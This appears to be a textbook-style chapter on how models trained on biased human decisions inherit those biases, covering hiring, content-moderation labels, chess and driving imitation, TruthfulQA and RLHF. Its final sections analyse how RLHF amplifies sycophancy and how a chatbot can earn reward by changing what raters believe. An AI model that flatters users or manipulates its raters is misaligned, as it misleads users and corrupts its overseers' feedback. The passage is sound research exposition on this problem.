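Counting people who were never searched as negative passes bias into the predictions, but the model may still rank people correctly if the deciders are inconsistent enough. Cowgill (2020) works this out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* for recruiters who decide which job applicants to interview. An applicant counts as a success only after receiving an offer, so applicants who were never interviewed count as failures.

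In Cowgill's theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. The stronger type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but passing moods and other random influences lead to the stronger type being chosen in a share q of the rounds. In the resulting data, the stronger type succeeds at a rate of q·p₁ and the weaker at (1 − q)·p₀. An algorithm that always picks the type with the higher recorded rate chooses the stronger one if

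q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 30%, the algorithm learns to pick the stronger type only if the recruiter chooses it more than a third of the time. If the recruiter chooses it 40% of the time, the recorded rates are 24% for the stronger type and 18% for the weaker. The algorithm then always picks the stronger type, and 60% of its choices pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's. If the recruiter chooses the stronger type only 20% of the time, the recorded rates are 12% and 24%, so the algorithm always picks the weaker type. Only 30% of its choices then pass, compared with the recruiter's 36%, because it has removed the noise that sometimes led the recruiter to a good decision. The greater the difference between the candidates, the less often the recruiter has to choose the stronger type for the algorithm to pick it.

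Even when the algorithm picks the right type, it underestimates how much better that type is. With q at 40%, the stronger candidates look a third better instead of twice as good. Cowgill's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's because bias can distort the predictions without changing who ranks highest.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer, without correcting for how recruiters had selected applicants. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode the recruiters' decisions for randomly chosen applicants. Candidates whom only the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept an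 offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, so they could not favor either group.

The algorithm also selected more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the experiment covered one job at one company in one location, and interviewers' opinions still determined the training labels. Cowgill shows that if interviewers undervalue a group strongly enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will correct the algorithm.

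The theory treats recruiters' unexplained choices as pure chance, while Rambachan and Roth treat the officers' unexplained choices as mostly well informed. If recruiters had interviewed unusual candidates only when they noticed something promising, those candidates' success would be weak evidence about similar people they rejected. A company can remove this doubt by choosing some interviewees at random. It may also need to do so once it adopts an algorithm, because consistent screening removes the chance variation in who gets interviewed that the next version could learn from.

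## Content moderation labels

A doctor can be wrong about whether an artery is blocked, and a judge can be wrong about whether a defendant will come to court. It is less clear that a moderator who removes a comment for being uncivil could be wrong about a fact. If no fact underlies the decision, a model that predicts what the moderator would decide may be exactly what a platform should want.

### From a report to a label

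A post usually reaches a reviewer because a user reported it or software flagged it. The reviewer compares it with the platform's policy and removes it or leaves it up, and the system logs the decision. *CoPE* (2025) describes how large platforms write black-and-white rules for frontline reviewers, so that different people reach the same decision, and then train models to predict those decisions. Specialists can examine only a tiny fraction of cases more carefully.

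The log contains no decision on posts that nobody reported or flagged. Counting them as acceptable repeats the mistake behind the label "diagnosed" in the hypothetical hospital. For example, abuse in a group whose members all approve of it would be labeled acceptable. Chang and Wiens use medical examples but expect this problem wherever biased decisions can affect the labeling.

Even a logged moderation decision may be weak evidence about the post. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million removals and approvals from 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. Most of the communities are political or controversial, and the data end in November 2022. Bots took 44% of the actions. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log only because moderators had put the whole conversation under review.

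Two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions in about one case in seven. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, and the human nearly always restored something the bot had removed. One racism filter caught a commenter who joked about being a "europoor", and a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". In such cases, a model learns to imitate the keyword filter if it is trained on the first action, and the human if it is trained on the last. When two humans disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had 51 more days of experience on average, which is weak evidence that reversals correct mistakes.

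### Asking about features or about the rule

Platforms can also pay people to label posts. It might seem safest to ask them only factual questions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and let software apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether a post breaks the rule.

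The researchers paired four datasets of 2,000 items each with rules: photographs of clothing with a dress code, photographs of meals with a school food policy, photographs of dogs with an apartment building's pet policy, and online comments with forum guidelines. Each rule prohibited three features. The forum, for example, banned obscene language, threats, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. In the "descriptive" condition, 20 people per item, who had not seen the rule, said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any of the three. In the "normative" condition, 20 other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and gave their reasons.

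The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was usually higher in the descriptive condition. The difference between conditions was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. By this measure, the effect was smallest for comments, the only dataset that resembles content moderation.

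Counting any yes as a violation could explain part of the gap. Someone with an independent 20% chance of saying yes to each of three doubtful features would record a violation 49% of the time. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the descriptive condition. Missing context did not explain the gap. It remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told descriptive labelers what the judgment was for, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10%.

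They suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation can harm someone. If p is the probability that an item breaks the rule, accusing is worthwhile when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

where c_F is the cost of a false accusation and c_M the cost of a missed violation. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad, it is 67%. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

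Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels, then tested them on new items with normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. However, the comment results varied considerably between training runs, and some of the statistical tests showed no significant difference.

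Correcting the error takes normative labels, which come from people who have read the actual rule. At a minimum, a developer needs enough of them to test the model. Raising the model's threshold might remove some of the false violations, but the gap varied so much between rules that choosing the new threshold would also require normative labels. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Study* that the researchers hoped to find out whether fine-tuning on a small number of normative labels would be enough. The team paid about $5,600 for all the comment labels, which covered 2,000 comments, 20 people per comment and three conditions. Labels aren't very expensive at this scale, but a platform with many rules that change often would have to keep paying for new ones.

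Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative labels as correct because the aim is to reproduce human decisions about violations. The experiment can't show that those labels are closer to the facts. The descriptive labels are also human judgments, since nobody measured the sugar in the meals.

### Whose judgments the labels record

Even when people have read the rule, their labels still depend on who they are. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed how closely a model can fit particular annotators. They used three datasets of questions or sentences that paid workers had written to test language understanding. Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy on all three by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although one of the gains could have been due to chance. On OpenBookQA, one of the three, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when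 the test examples came from workers who had written none of the training data.

Geva and colleagues checked whether examples by workers absent from the training set were simply harder. For each of the most productive workers, they held out everything the worker had written, then moved 10% to 30% of it into the training set. On two of the datasets, accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed to learn the worker's habits. Accuracy changed little on the third dataset, which had 380 workers and about 400,000 examples. A moderation model can't recognise reviewers by their writing style, because they don't write the posts they judge, but it can still learn the leanings they share.

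Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators of two widely used collections of tweets had more often labeled tweets as offensive or abusive when they contained markers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on one collection wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. Tweets counted as inoffensive if the original annotators had labeled them that way, so the classifier was harsher on the dialect than the annotators were.

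The researchers then asked new annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Without further information, annotators said yes 42.5% of the time. When told the dialect and asked to consider it, they said yes 33.1% of the time. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but others had probably misread the tweets.

Annotators' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, affect how they label posts. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found posts in African American English, so recruiting by race alone would not have balanced the ratings. In a pilot comparison,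 scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated more closely with racism ratings of anti-Black posts from annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than from those low in them (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed 16,221 Americans' opinions on whether to remove 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women wanted to remove the same comments slightly more often than men did (33% to 30%), and Asian respondents wanted removal most often of the racial groups (39%). Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 people and measured how much their decisions would reduce the toxicity that each group perceived. When the share of men in the pool of moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

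A representative pool of moderators did not protect all groups equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than others until they made up about 40% of the pool, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided. Black users had the smallest reductions among racial groups in all four pools that Chen and Lee based on real populations. These results come from simulations using human judgments, not from measurements of a platform or a trained model. The simulations score each group's protection by that group's own ratings, so they show whose standard prevails but not who is right about a comment.

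### Language models that read the policy

A large language model can apply a written policy without training on past decisions, so developers often use those decisions to test the model instead. *MoMoE* (2025) treats moderators' past removals as the ground truth for its evaluation. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) prompts ChatGPT to say whether a text will be deleted if posted in a given Reddit community, which is a question about the moderators' behavior.

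Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a community's name, description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They counted the moderators' last action as correct. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had an F1 score (averaged over the two answers) of 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on disputes between humans. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The model agreed somewhat more often with experienced moderators. Agreement also varied by community, typically from 46% to 60% in disputed cases.

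The models had only the comment and the rules, while moderators could also see the conversation and the user's history. Far more capable models are available now and may do better, but greater ability does not supply the missing information. The models may also have lacked knowledge of local customs. *SLM-Mod* (2024) found that small language models outperformed large ones at moderating Reddit communities, which makes sense if past removals reflect norms that the written rules leave out.

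Models given the same policy can still make different moderation decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated. When their decisions differed, the models also tended to cite different parts of the policy. People who judged which decision was better agreed with each other only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

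*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that agreement with moderators is the wrong test when a policy permits more than one decision, because a model can then differ from the moderator without making an error. In the paper's evaluation, most of the model's apparent false negatives were decisions the policy could support.

### Choosing the deciders

On one view, a violation is whatever a competent reviewer would decide is a violation. "Uncivil" has no meaning apart from people's standards of civility, so on this view a model that learns how the reviewer decides also learns what counts as a violation, and developers only have to decide which reviewers to model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) develops this position for cases where groups disagree and no further evidence would settle the matter. It argues that developers should choose openly whose judgment counts, because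 ordinary training makes the choice anyway, usually in favor of the largest group of annotators.

Suppose a share s_g of the reviewers belongs to group g, and that group would remove post x with probability p_g(x). A model trained on their decisions learns Σ s_g · p_g(x). If the platform wants to give the groups weights w_g instead, the model is off by

Σ (s_g − w_g) · p_g(x)

For example, 70% of women and 40% of men might want a comment removed. In a group of reviewers that is 90% men, 43% would want it removed, compared with 55% in a group with equal numbers of men and women. If the platform removes comments that more than half of reviewers want removed, the comment stays up with the mostly male group and comes down with the equal one.

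Jury learning corrects this by predicting each annotator's answer separately. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries of matching annotators from the dataset and predicts how each annotator would rate the post. It then averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median across juries. The model combines a language model with the kind of system that recommends films, so it can learn about one annotator from similar annotators.

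Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict individual jurors' ratings, using 107,620 comments with five ratings each, apparently from the same collection that Chen and Lee later used. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied and changed 14% of the classifications.

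The method can still work when its predictions for a few jurors are wrong, but not when errors affect most of them. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so a juror's predicted rating is partly a guess based on similar people. Developers still have to choose the jury themselves.

### Where reviewers can be wrong

The opposing view is that policies refer to things reviewers can get wrong. Guerdan and colleagues treat even toxicity as an unobserved quantity that annotations measure with error. The argument is easier to make for a rule against false claims about an election's date. If every reviewer believes the wrong date, they will all leave the false post up, and so will a jury of any composition.

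Disagreement among reviewers doesn't show which view is right. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they checked, but a claim can be false even if experts disagree about it. Reviewers can also agree completely about a matter of taste.

Both views allow that a logged decision can be mistaken. Many reviewers are exhausted, haven't read the whole conversation or don't understand the dialect. The views disagree about whether a decision could still be mistaken if every reviewer were rested, competent and fully informed. It could under some rules, but under others the idea of such a mistake makes little sense.

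| Rule against | What makes a post a violation | Suitable training target |
|---|---|---|
| Titles over a set length | A property that software can count | The count itself |
| False election dates, or publishing someone's home address | Facts outside the post | The result of an investigation |
| Threats, or organised raids on another community | Intent and context, which may stay uncertain | Decisions by reviewers who have seen the context |
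| Incivility or obscenity | The community's standards | Judgments of a deliberately chosen panel |

The Reddit logs roughly fit this division. Formatting rules made up almost 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes, while trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests models on a similar distinction by asking them whether the written policy and the available evidence are enough to decide a case.

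Many rules combine several of these elements. Whether a post is hate speech can depend on whom it refers to, whether the author is quoting someone, what a word means in the author's dialect, and how demeaning the post is. The first three are matters of fact, and reviewers can be wrong about them. Balagopalan and colleagues' results are a reason not to compute the verdict automatically from such facts. A platform can still give reviewers the facts before they decide, as the dialect experiment did, and train a model on the resulting decisions.

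## Imitating chess players, drivers and writers

Chess programs now play so much better than people that researchers can use the programs' evaluation of a move as the truth, whereas in content moderation sometimes only people's judgments can settle whether a decision was right. Chess also gives researchers an enormous record of human decisions, because people play more than a billion games a year online and the sites store every move.

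In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, each training example pairs a state s, such as a chess position, with the action a that the expert took. The model is a policy π(a|s), which assigns a probability to each possible action. Training minimizes the average of −log π(a|s). This is ordinary log loss with the state as X and the action as D, so the policy's probabilities approach the frequencies with which the experts chose each action, good or bad. Unlike a risk score, a policy acts, and its actions determine which states come next.

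### Predicting a chess player's next move

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) built a model called Maia to predict the moves people make, including bad ones. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500 and a tenth of players are above 2000. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia's design came from Leela, a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in 12 million games of self-play, whereas Maia learned from the same number of human games to move like the people who played them.

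Maia predicted between 46% and 53% of human moves, depending on the version and the players. Leela predicted at most 46%, and Stockfish, another leading program, between 33% and 41%. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Weakening a strong program did not have this effect. The strongest versions of Stockfish were generally the best at predicting even weak players, so a weakened program's mistakes differ from those people make. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious errors. Letting Maia search ahead, which is essential to Leela's strength, made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

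*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the original predicts 51.6%. Part of the gain may come from the preceding moves, which Maia-3 received as input in this test and the original did not. No model can get close to 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

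A model that imitates a weak player's mistake may still contain the information needed to avoid it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which it blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every setting. This is not very surprising, since the concepts depend only on the board, which was the same at every setting.

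Retraining the network's last layer, which converts internal activity into a move, gave stronger evidence. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on activity from the highest setting. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers generally did poorly on positions involving other concepts, so none produced strong play overall. The experiment also covered only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a higher setting.

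### Playing better than the players

Maia is designed to match the players it learned from, but a model trained on the same kind of record can also surpass them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to continue the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. The models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

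The setting that controls this is the sampling temperature, τ. Usually, a model with temperature τ picks move a with probability

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the model picks each move as often as the players did, and as τ approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the most common one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position. The effect of lowering the temperature then depends on which moves the other 60% choose.

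| Chance that the model plays the best move | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different mistakes, 10% of players each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One mistake that 60% of players make | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 (τ = 1) the model cannot beat the best player in the data, provided that all players contribute equally in every kind of position, because its expected result is then the average of theirs. A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which removes random mistakes but reinforces those the players share. It can even let a model trained on a single player who errs at random beat that player, just as models of individual bail judges outperformed those judges.

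Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players it was trained on made less varied choices. They could measure variety only in positions that came up often, mainly near the start and end of games, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also point out that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

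### Braking because the brake light is on

A chess model can see the same board as the player, but a driving policy may also see signs of what the driver has already decided. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and the light shows what the driver did in the previous frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 198 of the 200 frames, missing only the two where the driver starts and stops braking. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

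The antibiotic orders in the Epic Sepsis Model similarly reflected doctors' decisions. But doctors were still placing those orders when the model was in use, whereas a driving policy replaces the driver whose decisions it relies on.

Extra information can make a policy worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's inputs in several simple control tasks and video games, the resulting policies needed far more demonstrations to do well or failed completely. They also cite a driving simulation in which Wang and colleagues trained the same network with and without the car's recent positions.

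| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert's driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that better predicted held-out driving drove only about half as far as the other. A developer who chose between the two policies by their accuracy on recorded data would have picked the one that drove worse.

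Covering the dashboard solves the problem if somebody knows that the light is the cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also relies on knowing that the misleading input is the previous action. To find the misleading inputs automatically, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then measured how well it performed when acting on different subsets. In two simple control tasks, tens of trials were enough to recover most of the lost performance. Another option is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the policy ends up in, but this didn't help in the video games they tested.

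Researchers have since tried more specific remedies. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to direct the policy's attention to what mattered for their decisions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates information about the car's own motion from information about the road. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that planners can still achieve competitive driving scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions alone. A good score therefore does not show that a planner has used its camera images. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert, and that no fix has been shown to work on another form.

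### When the expert knew more

A policy can also fail because it lacks information the expert had. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in the record they open each box about half the time and always find a prize. A model trained on this record chooses a box at random, as it should, but then predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is 50%.

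The model has treated its own choice as though the expert had made it. In the notation of causal inference, P(prize | a) = 1 is the probability of finding the prize when the expert is seen choosing box a, while P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2 is the probability when someone who lacks the expert's knowledge chooses it. Similarly, a model that ordered tests at random in the hypothetical hospital and treated its own orders as a doctor's would overestimate the risk for nausea patients.

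When a model makes a series of choices, this mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by trying machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence from the expert, the probability rises to 33%, and machine 3 becomes the favorite. In two of three sample runs, the model settled mainly on a bad machine. When it learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three.

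More recordings of the expert do not help, because they all reflect the same hidden knowledge. One solution is to let the model choose an action, then have an expert who knows the answer give the right one. Another is to infer what the expert knew from what happened earlier. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses history this way, and distinguishes influences that only the expert sees from those that nobody sees, which add noise to the demonstrations. But a policy given the history may also learn to copy the previous action.

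Engineers sometimes give the demonstrator private information on purpose. They often train a robot in simulation by having it copy a teacher program that knows where every object is. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) points out that two situations may look identical to the robot but require different actions. If the teacher pushes left in half of such cases and right in the other half, a robot trained to minimize squared error will push straight ahead, which the teacher never does.

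### Text as a record of what people assert

A language model's initial training is also behavioral cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the experts are everyone who wrote the training data. The model has no access to the writers' private information, such as what they had seen or checked. Someone who writes that a restaurant serves tacos has usually read the menu. A model can produce the same sentence without having seen a menu, and then treat that sentence as evidence that the restaurant serves tacos. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter a great deal only when the conversation doesn't supply enough information.

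Language models can also repeat writers' mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the training text. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you break a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with a remark about glass reflecting light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

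Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary questions. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, which raised the scores of models that said little. But the trend with size is what one would expect if larger models were better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

These scores show what imitation alone can produce, but they don't measure how often current chatbots repeat misconceptions. Current chatbots are far more capable, and their developers train them further with methods that reward something other than likely text, as Lin and colleagues recommended. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for years.

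Imitating many writers can also produce a model that answers more questions correctly than any of them could. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on the output of 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of a set of invented facts. Because the experts' errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when sampled at a low temperature.

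Real misconceptions are often shared, so a vote may not correct them. Abreu and colleagues describe another mechanism, which depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each averages 60% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, 78% of the statements are correct, and a model that reproduces them does better than either expert. If both write equally about everything, the advantage disappears. If people who believe a superstition write about it more than people who don't, the effect reverses.

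### Inferring what people want

In chess, we can assume that both players want to win. In other settings, a system meant to help people rather than copy their mistakes has to infer their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from a person's behavior. This function scores how desirable each action is in each state. A common assumption is that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This assumption doesn't account for systematic errors, so the method interprets them as preferences.

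Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior cannot settle the matter without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any R, some planner produces exactly that policy. A chess player who keeps losing the queen, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

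| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With certain recurring mistakes |
| To lose | With the same process applied to the opposite goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever the goal |

All four descriptions predict the same moves, so watching more games will not show which is right. Choosing the simplest does not help either. The last two need little more than a list of what the player does in each position, while the first must also distinguish the player's goal from the player's mistakes. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back. These claims are partly informal, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions.

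Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree about when somebody has made a mistake, which suggests that they share assumptions about what others want. A system would need similar assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for instance, tests a method that estimates the expertise of six demonstrators, some of whom act optimally as little as 5% of the time. The researchers set one of the method's parameters to match the average share of optimal actions, which they knew because they had constructed the data.

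Language models can overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems for which the real choices were known. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that choice. The correlation between the models' predictions and people's choices was only moderate, at 0.64 at best.

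Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's preferences from a choice. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. The models may therefore have learned how people explain behavior better than they learned how people behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text, with many mistakes removed, may contribute to this, but did not test the idea. Newer models may predict choices better, but agreement with people's explanations would not be evidence that they do.

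### When people know that a model is learning from them

All of these methods assume that collecting people's choices as training data doesn't change how they behave. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tests this assumption in five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals changed their behavior to teach it to be fair, even when they would not benefit from the training.

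A record of the participants' choices poorly predicts which offers people would normally accept, but it may better reflect which offers they think an AI should make. Participants kept to their new behavior when they played again, even though they knew their responses would no longer train an AI.

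## Preference ratings in the training of chatbots

Chatbot developers collect human judgments specifically to train models. A language model that has only learned to continue text repeats what people tend to write, so developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is further behavioral cloning. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters only have to say which of two answers is better, rather than write a good answer themselves.

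*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that such comparisons could teach simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, even when non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that one person made in less than an hour. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a clumsier backflip.

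### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three steps. The model produces pairs of answers, and people choose the one they prefer from each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Finally, they adjust the chatbot (called the policy) so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

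Suppose raters compare a fluent wrong answer with a plainer right one, and 80% of them prefer the wrong one. Developers fit the reward model with log loss, so its prediction approaches 80%, just as a model of doctors' decisions approaches the share of patients they test. Solving σ(d) = 0.8 gives the difference between the two scores:

d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The wrong answer gets the higher score. The standard error of this estimate is 0.25 with 100 independent raters and 0.025 with 10,000. Adding raters makes the estimate of the wrong answer's advantage more precise but does not reduce that advantage.

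Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what optimization does with such a reward. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r), where k is the strength of the optimization. The odds of the wrong answer therefore grow by a factor of 4^k. If the model can give only these two answers, its share of wrong answers changes as follows:

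| Strength k | Starting from 25% wrong | Starting from 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% |
| 3 | 96% | 39% |

A model that seldom gives the wrong answer before optimization is partly protected from the raters' shared errors. If 80% of raters had instead preferred the right answer, optimization with k = 2 would have cut wrong answers from 25% to 2%, even though a single rater would err 20% of the time. Like a lower temperature in the chess models, optimization removes the raters' noise and strengthens their shared errors.

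Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any further training. The model writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and wrong answers score higher than right ones, the chance of keeping a wrong answer is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 68% for N = 4 and 99% for N = 16.

When a question has many possible answers, as real questions do, the strength of people's preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer the agreeing answer to a tenth correction. If the ten corrections are equally common, the log-odds in favor of agreeing average (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the formula above describes the raters correctly, the sign of this average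 determines which way weak optimization pushes the model. Here the average is negative, so weak optimization would push the model away from agreeing, even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the ten corrections.

### Influencing the rater

A hospital risk score trained on doctors' past decisions can learn their mistakes, but it cannot have caused them, because the doctors made those decisions before the score was trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers written by the chatbot being trained, so it can earn more reward by changing what the raters believe.

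The formula for yes/no labels in the hypothetical hospital shows the difference. If α is the share of right answers that raters reject and β is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

approval = (1 − α − β) · accuracy + β

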